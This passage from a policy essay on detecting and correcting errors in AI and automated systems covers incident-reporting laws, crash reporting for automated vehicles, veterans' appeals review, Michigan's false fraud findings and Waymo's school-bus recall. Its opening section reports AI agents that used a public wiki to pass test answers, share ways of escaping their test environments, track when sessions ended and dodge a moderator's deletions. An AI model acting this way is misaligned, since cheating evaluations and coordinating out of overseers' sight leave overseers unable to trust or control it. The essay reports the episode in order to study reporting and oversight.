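OpenAI's agents also used an outside website, DSEwiki, as a message board. DSEwiki was a German-language wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI did not tell the public what had happened until independent researchers had published the evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes their findings.

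The agents were doing timed exercises that required them to look things up online. They used the wiki to pass answers to one another, share ways of escaping their test environments and work out when their sessions would end. They first posted there on 24 May 2026. A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them, according to Willison, a programmer who compiled a database of the edits. Activity then grew to about 13,000 edits in the week beginning 16 June. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

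On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site in a way that looked human, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests someone at the company knew about the wiki by then. The researchers published their report on 4 September, 75 days after those visits, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the following day.

The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, under more than 3,700 names. Other accounts give lower figures, such as the 14,666 edits in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), perhaps because they count different things. No standard settles whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. A regulator comparing companies by number of incidents would need to know whether the wiki counted as one incident or 17,000.

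OpenAI says it stayed silent because it had classed the behaviour as a research matter, which it would normally describe in a technical publication. This explanation concerns the second component of the delay, recognising that an event is reportable. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it within a day. It now accepts that the distinction is becoming harder to maintain, and has promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, including behaviour that doesn't resemble a security incident.

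None of the rules in the table clearly covered the wiki. Nobody was hurt, and filling an abandoned website with notes would be hard to call serious harm to property. California's fourth category might conceivably have applied, because some agents were sharing ways around their restrictions, but only if OpenAI concluded that this materially increased a catastrophic risk. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported before the researchers published.

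Even a prompt report might not have become public, because under all four rules reports go to an authority rather than to the people or organisations affected. The moderator could have gone on deleting pages without knowing who was writing them.

After the report appeared, volunteers searched for similar traces elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says they linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and nobody had established which company ran the agents on most of the new sites. Until somebody does, no company can be held to a duty to report that activity. New York Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether the wiki incident proved the need for mandatory requirements, Fortune (2026) reports. The incident is a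 good argument for a requirement that covers such behaviour, but it was not discovered through the duties that already existed in the EU and California.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The reporting duty for automated cars has a longer record. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered more than a hundred companies to report crashes involving two kinds of automation. With an automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, software drives the car. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, software steers and controls the speed while a person supervises, so a crash may result from a mistake by the software, the person or both.

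The order avoids two weaknesses of the AI laws. First, a crash is reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the software was to blame. A company can't delay its report by debating the cause, and a crash still counts if the system hands control back just before impact. Second, the reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice, which NHTSA defines broadly enough to include an unverified customer complaint or a news story.

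Originally, companies had one day to report a crash if someone died or needed hospital treatment, an airbag inflated, a vehicle had to be towed, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to report less serious crashes of automated driving systems once a month.

NHTSA's first data release covered about ten months, to mid-May 2022. It listed 392 crashes with driver assistance, in which six people died, and 130 with automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, or about 70 percent. Nobody could tell from the reports whether Tesla's cars were more dangerous, because companies did not have to report the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Tesla had many such vehicles on the road, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while many other manufacturers depend on customers, police or lawyers to tell them about crashes.

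Differences in how manufacturers learn of crashes can distort comparisons between them. Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes. The first receives data automatically and learns of 900, while the second relies on customers and learns of 200. If both comply fully, the first will appear to have more than four times as many crashes. Even under a broad definition of notice, a company can't report a crash it never hears about.

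Other gaps arise when companies know about an incident but report it late or incompletely. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco, after another vehicle knocked her into its path. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and separately paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes several months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection. Published reports can also be hard to use, because companies may mark descriptions of a crash as confidential.

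Incident reports have let regulators compare crashes and find possible faults that no driver could have recognised from a single one. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after it identified four reported crashes in which cars using the company's "Full Self-Driving" software had encountered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

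NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle had to be towed, and they have to report minor crashes of automated driving systems only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The changes reduce paperwork, and a few extra days rarely matter when the aim is to find patterns. But the changes also make report counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, so a fall in the number of reports after that date doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer crashes.

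### Proposals after the 2026 incidents

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has proposed changes that would make reporting laws cover many more events. Its policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had attacked, and the developers themselves. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps.

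The brief recommends requiring developers to report near misses and extending the duty to what models do during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these changes would remove both EU disputes over the Hugging Face breach. They would probably also have covered the wiki if the law had defined a near miss to include agents working around their restrictions. OpenAI would then have had to report it after learning of it, perhaps in late June, though the moderator would still have noticed first.

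GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack was voluntary, and OpenAI set its limits. GovAI would require developers to make it possible to tell which agent did what. Shared credentials had made this difficult at OpenAI. GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. According to LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, state laws require reports without specifying what evidence companies must keep or what investigation should follow.

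The remaining recommendations are to test a safe harbour, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan and carry out repairs and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review that followed the Medicare portal incident, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Under these recommendations, the government will consider a duty to notify the authorities within set times of misbehaviour by models or cyber incidents involving autonomous agents, but it has not yet agreed to impose one. It also plans a new AI safety regulator and will consider requiring companies to maintain safety controls throughout development and to allow independent assessments of their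 models.

One recommendation is in tension with GovAI's safe harbour. Australia will consider making it a crime to develop a model that carries out harmful actions if the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. That could make companies more careful, but it could also convince their lawyers that an early, candid report is an admission of guilt, unless the law protects such reports.

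### Too many reports and too much exposure

A broad duty could flood a regulator with reports, depending on where the threshold lies. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months. If ten developers each reported alerts at that rate, a regulator would receive 2,000 a month. Reviewing them at two hours each would take about 25 full-time staff, which is expensive but possible. If developers had to report every time an agent misstated what it had done, the number could reach the hundreds of thousands, and the serious cases would be hard to find among the rest.

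One possible solution is to follow the vehicle order, which requires quick reports of serious crashes and monthly reports of minor ones. AI developers could likewise report serious near misses individually and send only monthly counts of the others, broken down by type. Aviation regulators already handle large numbers of reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send around 100,000 voluntary reports a year to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, mostly about human decisions and near misses.

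Companies also fear that a report will be used against them in court or by another regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, because they are otherwise reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. The Commission has taken the smaller step of stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement doesn't stop a victim from suing over the facts in the report.

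The aviation system offers stronger protection. NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules. NASA also removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI safe harbour could have similar limits, reducing penalties for the reported failure while leaving victims' claims intact. It should exclude false or incomplete reports. Otherwise, a company in Cruise's position could claim protection for a report that left out the worst part of the incident.

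### The motive not to look

If a duty starts only when a company knows of an incident, the company can avoid it by not finding out. Suppose a company thinks only of its own costs. It will look for incidents only if

*cost of reporting an incident < chance that an outsider exposes it × cost of exposure*

Reporting an incident might cost a company $2 million in investigations, legal fees and lost business. If outsiders would expose 5 percent of incidents, and each exposure costs $20 million, then not knowing about an incident is cheaper, at an average of $1 million. Shorter deadlines and larger fines for late reports don't change this, because they apply only to incidents the company knows about.

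Real companies have other reasons to look. They want their products to work, and an undetected fault may cause something worse later. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched millions of records in 2026 when no law clearly required it, though only after the Hugging Face attack. The calculation still shows how different remedies help. A safe harbour reduces what a company stands to lose by reporting, while outside researchers and whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the EU AI Office's anonymous channel for people who work with AI developers. The general complaints tool is less useful here because it isn't anonymous and excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

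A duty to monitor addresses the motive more directly, because it makes not looking a violation in itself. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout each system's lifetime, under a written plan. A regulator could therefore penalise a company that had never checked its hiring program for inadequate monitoring, even if nobody had found a particular incident, and the company could not defend itself by saying it was unaware of any serious incident. In the example above, looking becomes cheaper than not looking if the expected penalty for not looking is more than $1 million for each incident the company would have found.

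Like Article 73, Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, and the main rules for those have been postponed. The words "keep track of" in Article 55 imply some monitoring of general-purpose models, and the code of practice commits its signatories to look for signs of serious incidents in outside sources such as news reports and research. California's law has no comparable general duty to search for incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to create such a duty for models in training or evaluation. The proposal covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would fit the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the wiki case, because anyone could edit the wiki.

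Monitoring also has to work, because a company could satisfy an inspector with a plan, a dashboard and a program that almost never raises an alert. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents, so automated monitoring misses many incidents even at companies that use it extensively. A regulator can test a company's monitoring by auditing a random sample of the records from which the company reported nothing. If the audit finds reportable incidents, the regulator can check whether the company's staff had seen them. If they had, the company broke its duty to report, and if not, it needs to fix its monitoring.

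## From a detected error to a corrected one

After an error is reported to a regulator, the institution still has to correct the cause and any past decisions that went wrong for the same reason.

### The steps after detection

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets help with rent. A caseworker notices that the system denied a tenant help because it read her monthly pay as weekly pay, which made her income look about four times as high as it was.

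Someone first confirms the error by checking the payslip. The city can then stop the harm before anyone knows the cause, for instance by sending every application with a monthly payslip to staff. If the system wrongly refuses 40 people a day and the repair takes 20 days, this prevents 800 wrong refusals. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, took a similar step in 2026, when its cars sometimes slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), all the affected vehicles had received an "interim remedy" by the time Waymo filed the recall in May.

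Next, engineers look for the cause. They might give the system the same payslip in different layouts and find that it misreads one payroll company's layout. Staff can then search for every past application with a payslip from that company. They should include approvals, because the same fault could make the system read weekly pay as monthly pay and approve tenants who earn too much.

The engineers change the system, and the city decides the affected cases again. The city may reasonably choose not to reclaim money from tenants who received it in good faith, but it should still count those approvals as errors. It then explains the error to the people it wrongly refused and pays them without making them apply again. Some may have lost their homes in the meantime, and late rent payments won't undo that.

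Finally, the city tests the fix, first on the old cases and then on a random sample of new decisions. It still owes money to the people it refused earlier, though it may be tempted to stop once the system works again and no new complaints arrive.

### An experiment with veterans' appeals

The best experiment on whether checking leads to correction comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where about 90 human judges decided some 50,000 cases a year, mostly about disability compensation. For nearly 15 years, the Board drew 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions at random for review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

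The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce remands, in which a higher court sends a decision back to the Board. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands.

The random draw makes this finding convincing. Difficult cases and careless judges were as likely to turn up among the reviewed drafts as among the others, so the two groups should have differed on average only in whether anyone had reviewed them:

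*effect of review = remand rate of reviewed cases − remand rate of unreviewed cases*

If the attorneys had instead picked drafts that looked weak, the reviewed cases might have come back more often even if the reviews had helped.

The large number of cases also makes the effect of review easier to detect. If attorneys reviewed 30,000 of 600,000 drafts and the court sent back 10 percent of the unreviewed decisions, chance alone would move the difference between the two groups' remand rates by about 0.35 percentage points either way. If the attorneys found errors in 7 percent of the drafts they reviewed, and the court would otherwise have sent back half of the drafts with errors, correcting them would lower the remand rate by 3.5 points, about ten times the variation due to chance.

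If the memos taught judges to write better decisions in all their cases, both groups would have improved equally, and the comparison would still have found a difference of zero. But the court still sent back more than 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed between 2019 and 2022, so any such improvement was probably small.

### Why the reviews changed so little

The researchers blame the requirement that the programme produce an accuracy rate. The Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate, and such performance measures affected its funding. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) says that the reviewers counted errors very leniently. When they found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three quarters of the time.

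A stricter standard would have given judges more errors to correct, but it would also have lowered the published accuracy rate. David Ames, who used to run the review office and co-wrote the study, said its attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress and other overseers by appearing accurate.

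In the Board's defence, a remand doesn't prove that the veteran should have won. Most remands concern how well the Board explained its reasoning, which it considers a subjective standard, and the court rarely reverses a decision outright. But remands are still a fair measure of this programme, because reducing them was one of its stated goals.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar problems years later. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told a House subcommittee that reviewers still counted only errors the Board called "undebatable". Judges could ignore the memos, and the Board did not check whether they had corrected anything before the decisions went out.

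The reviewers also saw too few drafts to correct many errors one by one. In 2022 they found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked under the Board's newer appeals process. At that rate, about 1,900 of the 23,529 decisions issued under that process contained an error, even by the Board's narrow definition. Correcting all 144 would have fixed less than 8 percent of them. The Board could have prevented many more by finding common causes. Three of the four most common types of error had stayed the same for three years, but the Board had not fully analysed the causes.

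Since December 2024, the Board's procedures have required judges to answer each memo within ten days and say whether they will correct the error. According to updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), officials say most judges agree to do so. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a corrected decision, though, and as of March 2025 the Board had not finished a plan for studying why errors happen.

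Ames and colleagues propose an alternative to the old programme, based on a pilot that Ames designed while he ran the review office. They argue that neither courts nor managers can fix the problem alone, and that agencies need better internal management, outside intervention, and oversight by the people affected.

Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, give more detailed advice to agencies in general. They recommend experienced, independent reviewers whom judges respect. Reviewers should give feedback quickly, include the staff who draft decisions in that feedback, and tell people when they find no error. Agencies should also use recurring errors to develop training or clearer rules. The Social Security Administration did this when its reviews showed that judges kept making certain mistakes because its own policy was ambiguous.

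They also suggest testing the reviewers' standard. If courts are as likely to send back a decision that passed review as one that nobody reviewed, the standard is probably too lenient. Their advice rests mainly on agencies' experience and management research, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the old programme failed. For example, they favour review before a decision goes out, but the Board already reviewed drafts at that stage, so good timing is not enough.

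### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan shows how long it can take to decide past cases again. From late 2013 to mid-2015, the state used an automated system, MiDAS, to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had automatically imposed large fines.

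The state estimated the error rate by having people review old cases, but the result depended on which cases they reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases and that the first review, which covered only some of them, found 93 percent of the findings wrong. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 staff had reviewed 14,454 cases from a group of 28,000 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent. One possible reason for the gap is that the groups contained different shares of fully automatic decisions, since the figures in Psyche show that MiDAS was wrong far more often when it decided alone than when people took part. Because the shares may have differed, neither percentage can be applied to the whole caseload.

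The agency's practice of spreading people's wages evenly over a quarter accounted for 72 percent of the 6,872 reversals. Someone who was unemployed for nine weeks and then earned $1,300 a week for four weeks would appear to have earned $400 in each of the 13 weeks, including the nine in which they rightly claimed benefits. The rule was flawed, so MiDAS would have made the same mistake whenever it applied the rule to someone with uneven earnings. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

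Michigan could not rerun these cases with a better rule because it didn't have weekly wage data and often struggled to get it from employers. It therefore reversed the fraud finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Some of the people it cleared may have claimed too much, so a reversal means the state lacked good evidence of fraud and doesn't always mean the person was innocent. Putting the burden of proof on the accuser was still the right choice, and it let the state close cases that might otherwise have stayed open indefinitely.

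Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and finished its review two years later. At that point, it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Compensation for the wider damage took much longer. People who had lost wages or tax refunds sued, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payments due by the end of March, according to the State of Michigan's *Class action settlement approved by Court of Claims* (2024). By then, more than ten years had passed since the first false accusations.

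The settlement also reached far fewer people than the false accusations had. The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that in 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people eligible, and 3,206 of them (39 percent) filed claims. The people the court excluded could still benefit from the earlier refunds.

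To receive a payment, people had to register and submit a claim form by April 2023 (State of Michigan, *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April*, 2023). The remedy depended on victims coming forward, even though the state had records of whom it had accused and what it had taken. The state could have calculated a basic payment for the money it seized and sent it without a form. A form makes sense for hardship that only the victim knows about, such as an eviction.

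Replacing the technology took even longer. In December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still planning to replace its "antiquated" system (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). The replacement was less urgent once trained staff were making the fraud decisions.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo fixed its software much faster than Michigan reviewed its cases, but the fix did not solve the problem. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped buses in Austin. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and the school district reported them to the police, according to Education Week (2026).

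Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to stay out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update released on 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

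Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Waymo engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped while the bus's lights were flashing or its arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

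Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December. By the time it filed the report on 10 December, every affected car already had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's safety chief promising to keep analysing the cars' performance and make any necessary fixes.

The school district doubted that the fix worked. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. The later violations are stronger evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports one on 1 December, and two more followed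 on 12 and 14 January 2026.

The 12 January case probably had a different cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Both the software and the worker contributed to this error, and changing how the car weighs blocking a bus could not have corrected the worker's answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, so the Waymo car's behavior was not unusually bad by local standards.

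The fix may have reduced the violations without ending them. The district had counted about 1.5 a week up to 20 November. When the NTSB opened its investigation about nine weeks later, on 23 January, the total was 23, four more than on 20 November. If six of those weeks were school weeks, the old rate would have produced about nine violations on average, and four or fewer only about 5 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate, because Waymo may have changed how much it drove near schools and the district may have found some violations late.

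After the repair, Waymo could replay the recorded encounters to test whether its cars still drove past stopped buses for the reason its engineers had identified. It also needed to know whether the cars still passed stopped buses for any reason, which only evidence from the road could show. The bus cameras were especially useful for this because the school district controlled them.

A short period without violations would not have been enough to confirm that the fix worked. At 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without any would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time even if the fix had done nothing. It would take about 20 school weeks without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate had fallen by at least 90 percent.

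In the meantime, the district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. This would have protected them whatever the cause of the violations. The car that passed the bus on 12 January did so at 7:55 a.m., within those hours.

### What AI makes easier and harder

Within 12 days of starting to install the update, Waymo had changed how 3,067 cars drive. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had to persuade each judge separately, and a judge could read a memo and carry on as before. If an institution has kept an earlier version of an AI system that doesn't have the fault, it can also return to that version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

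Old cases are also easier to decide again, provided the records contain the facts the decision depends on. Suppose a system made 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 were wrong. Engineers correct it and run it on all the old cases. The new version corrects 1,800 of the errors but makes mistakes in 300 cases that the old version got right. If the institution replaces all the old decisions with the new ones, 500 errors remain. If people instead check the 2,100 cases where the two versions disagree, they can keep the 1,800 corrections and reject the 300 new mistakes, which leaves 200 errors.

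Those last 200 stay hidden because both versions make the same mistake. A language model may also answer differently each time it runs, so some disagreements between versions will have nothing to do with the fix. Engineers may therefore need to run each case several times.

Fast updates are risky because a bad change reaches every copy as quickly as a good one. The feature that stopped Waymo's cars from blocking buses had existed before August without causing this problem. The fault appeared only when engineers changed a different part of the software, which predicts what others will do. A repair can also have side effects. If engineers make a car too reluctant to move near any large vehicle with flashing lights, it might stay put in front of an ambulance. Releasing a fix gradually, as Waymo did, limits the damage if the fix is wrong.

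With conventional software, engineers can often find and rewrite the faulty rule, such as the one that averaged wages in Michigan. A model that learned from examples may have no such rule. Engineers can give it new instructions or add a filter that blocks the wrong output, but the underlying tendency remains and may show up in cases they don't cover. They can also retrain the model on corrected examples, but that may not remove the cause either.

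Imagine that the city's rent system learned from old decisions in which staff had wrongly refused 2,000 self-employed tenants. Engineers add 100 corrected cases and train it again. The training data still contains 20 wrong examples for every corrected one, so the model will probably keep refusing such tenants. Removing the 2,000 wrong decisions would work better, but somebody has to find them first. The model may also memorize the 100 corrected cases without learning the general rule that self-employed people can qualify. It would then pass a test on those cases but fail on the next applicant.

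### Regression tests built from past failures

A regression test is a stored case with a known right answer that engineers run on every new version before releasing it. It catches an old error that has come back, and a collection of these tests can also reveal when a fix has broken something else. Regression tests resemble the known-answer tests that monitoring teams send to a live system, but engineers use these to decide whether to release a version.

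To turn a real failure into a test case, engineers save everything the system received when it made the mistake, including earlier messages and any documents. A competent reviewer then writes down the right answer. For an open-ended task, the reviewer can state a condition that any acceptable answer must meet. For example, the agent must not confirm an order containing milk for a customer with a dairy allergy.

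The engineers should next run the test on the faulty version. If that version passes, the test doesn't reproduce the error, so passing it wouldn't show that the repaired version is fixed. They then add variations, because a system can learn to handle one payslip or one street corner without handling others like it. Some variations should call for the opposite response. Waymo's tests, for example, would need both cases in which a car must wait for a school bus and cases in which it really is blocking a bus and should move, because a version that never moves would pass every test of the first kind.

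A test case needs more than one run if the system's answers vary by chance. A faulty version that makes a particular mistake in 20 percent of runs will pass a single run 80 percent of the time. The formula used for random audits gives about 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once, or about 300 if it occurs in only 1 percent of runs. Engineers may reserve that many runs for serious failures and test minor ones less often.

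Engineers should also keep some of the test cases out of the training data, or the model may simply learn the answers. As with known-answer tests, someone has to update the right answers when the rules change. Otherwise, engineers may "repair" a correct version so that it follows the old rule.

Tests should include any people who take part in the decisions. Replaying the 12 January encounter with a correct answer from the remote assistant would test only the car. Waymo could also mix recorded scenes with known answers into its assistants' normal work and measure how often they misjudge a bus's signals. If they often do, the company could require a second person to agree before a car drives past a bus, or have the car wait whenever the assistant's answer conflicts with what its own cameras detect.

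The collection grows with every error that audits, monitors or complaints uncover. A collection based on complaints alone would consist mostly of wrong refusals, and adding confirmed errors from random audits prevents this.

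## Appeals and systematic checks compared and combined

Complaints and audits find different errors, so the regression tests based on them also differ. The table compares appeals with the five systematic mechanisms as they usually work. Laws or an institution's own rules can change many of the entries.

| Mechanism | Errors it can find | Who must act first | Speed | Cost per error found | Is the person heard? | Must a wrong decision change? |
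|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Those that hurt someone who notices and can contest them | The affected person | Days to years | Low for the institution, often high for the person | Yes | Yes, if the appeal succeeds |
| Random audit | Any kind common enough to turn up in a sample | The institution | Weeks to months | High if errors are rare | Rarely | Not usually |
| Automated review | Those the reviewer can recognise from the record | The institution | Seconds to hours, sometimes before the output takes effect | Mostly the cost of checking false alarms | No | No, but it can hold an action back |
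| Statistical monitoring | Changes in the error rate, not single errors | The institution | Days to weeks after a change | Low for each change, plus the search for a cause | No | No |
| Look-back review | Past errors that left searchable traces | The institution, often after bad news elsewhere | Months to years after the error | Low for a known cause, high for unfamiliar errors | Rarely | Not usually |
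| Mandatory incident reporting | Serious events that somebody has already noticed | Staff who know of the event | Hours to weeks after they learn of it | Low for the authority | Rarely | Some laws require a repair of the cause |

The most important difference between appeals and systematic checks is who starts them. Only the affected person can start an appeal, and people have little reason to challenge a decision in their favor, so appeals almost never catch wrong approvals. The institution can start most systematic checks itself, which lets it find both wrong approvals and wrong denials. But it can also avoid bad news by cancelling an audit, which is easier than stopping a wronged person from appealing.

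Appeals are better than audits at correcting an error once it has been confirmed. A person who wins an appeal gets a new decision, while an audit may produce only a percentage, or a memo that the decision-maker can ignore, as judges could at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. An institution can close much of this gap by reopening every case in which its auditors confirm an error, without waiting for the person to apply.

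How much more work audits take than appeals to find an error depends on how common errors are. At an overturn rate of 80 percent, an appeal body hears five cases for every four it overturns. If a system is wrong 8 percent of the time, auditors have to read 12 or 13 files on average to find one error, and at 0.1 percent they have to read 1,000. But an audit also provides an error rate, which appeals alone can't provide.

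### How appeals and audits measure each other

Suppose an AI system refuses 10,000 benefit claims and an appeal body overturns 120 of the refusals. Auditors draw 1,000 of the 10,000 at random and find that 80 were wrong, including 12 that the appeal body had already overturned. Since 8 percent of the sample was wrong, about 800 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong. Since the appeal body had overturned 12 of the 80 wrong refusals in the sample, appeals corrected about 15 percent of the errors.

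The total can also be estimated by a second route. If the 120 overturned refusals are 15 percent of all the errors, there must be about 800 errors. In general, as with two reviewers who check the same decisions:

*total errors ≈ errors on the first list × errors on the second list / errors on both lists*

Here the formula gives 120 × 80 / 12 = 800. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Only one of the two lists has to be a random sample of the errors. People choose whether to appeal, but the auditors are equally likely to select any wrong refusal, whether or not anyone appealed it.

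The audit alone gives a more precise total, with a 95 percent interval of about 650 to 980 errors. The estimate from the overlap depends on only 12 cases, so its interval is much wider, at about 490 to 1,360. The overlap is more useful for measuring what share of the errors appeals caught. That share was somewhere between 9 and 24 percent, so even at the high end appeals missed about three quarters of the errors.

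Appeals can also test the auditors. A random tenth of the refusals should include about 12 of the 120 that the appeal body overturned, and in the example the auditors judged all 12 to be wrong. If they had judged 4 of those 12 refusals correct, they would have found 76 errors. The audit alone would then put the total at 760, while the overlap formula would give 120 × 76 / 8 = 1,140. That gap would be a reason to reread the four disputed files. The appeal body may have been too generous, or the claimants may have supplied documents that the auditors never saw.

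Together, the two routes found 120 + 80 − 12 = 188 wrong refusals, which leaves about 612 that nobody has identified. Errors may be common even among cases that nobody appealed. Ho and colleagues cite a quality assurance study of decisions by human judges, in which errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in all cases.

The formula can go badly wrong if neither list is random. Suppose there really are 800 wrong refusals, and the second list comes from a charity that knows of 80. The charity helps its clients to appeal, so 40 of them have already won. The formula gives 120 × 80 / 40 = 240 errors, less than a third of the true number. Now suppose the second list comes from a program that checks only small claims, which people rarely bother to appeal. If only 4 of its 80 errors are also on the appeals list, the formula gives 2,400, three times the true number. In general:

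*estimated total = true total / k*

Here *k* is the probability that an error on the second list is also on the first, divided by the probability that any error is on the first. In the charity's case, 50 percent of the errors on the second list were also on the appeals list, compared with 15 percent of errors overall, so *k* is about 3.3. An institution that has only complaints, press reports and appeals will often have the same problem, because the same well-informed people tend to use all three. The formula will then make its system look better than it is.

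### Turning complaints into a systematic signal

A single complaint rarely shows whether an error is isolated, but many complaints about the same system can. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe a way to collect such reports about AI systems, which they first proposed in 2025. People who use a particular system, or whom it affects, report specific bad experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and decides in advance what kind of pattern will lead to action, such as a return to an earlier version of the model.

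The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. The developer knows when it changed the model and can repair it, but can also ignore or hide the results. A hospital that collects doctors' reports about an AI note-taking program can't rewrite the program, but it can warn its staff if the program often makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. An outside charity might have to rely on publicity or a lawsuit, and may run out of money.

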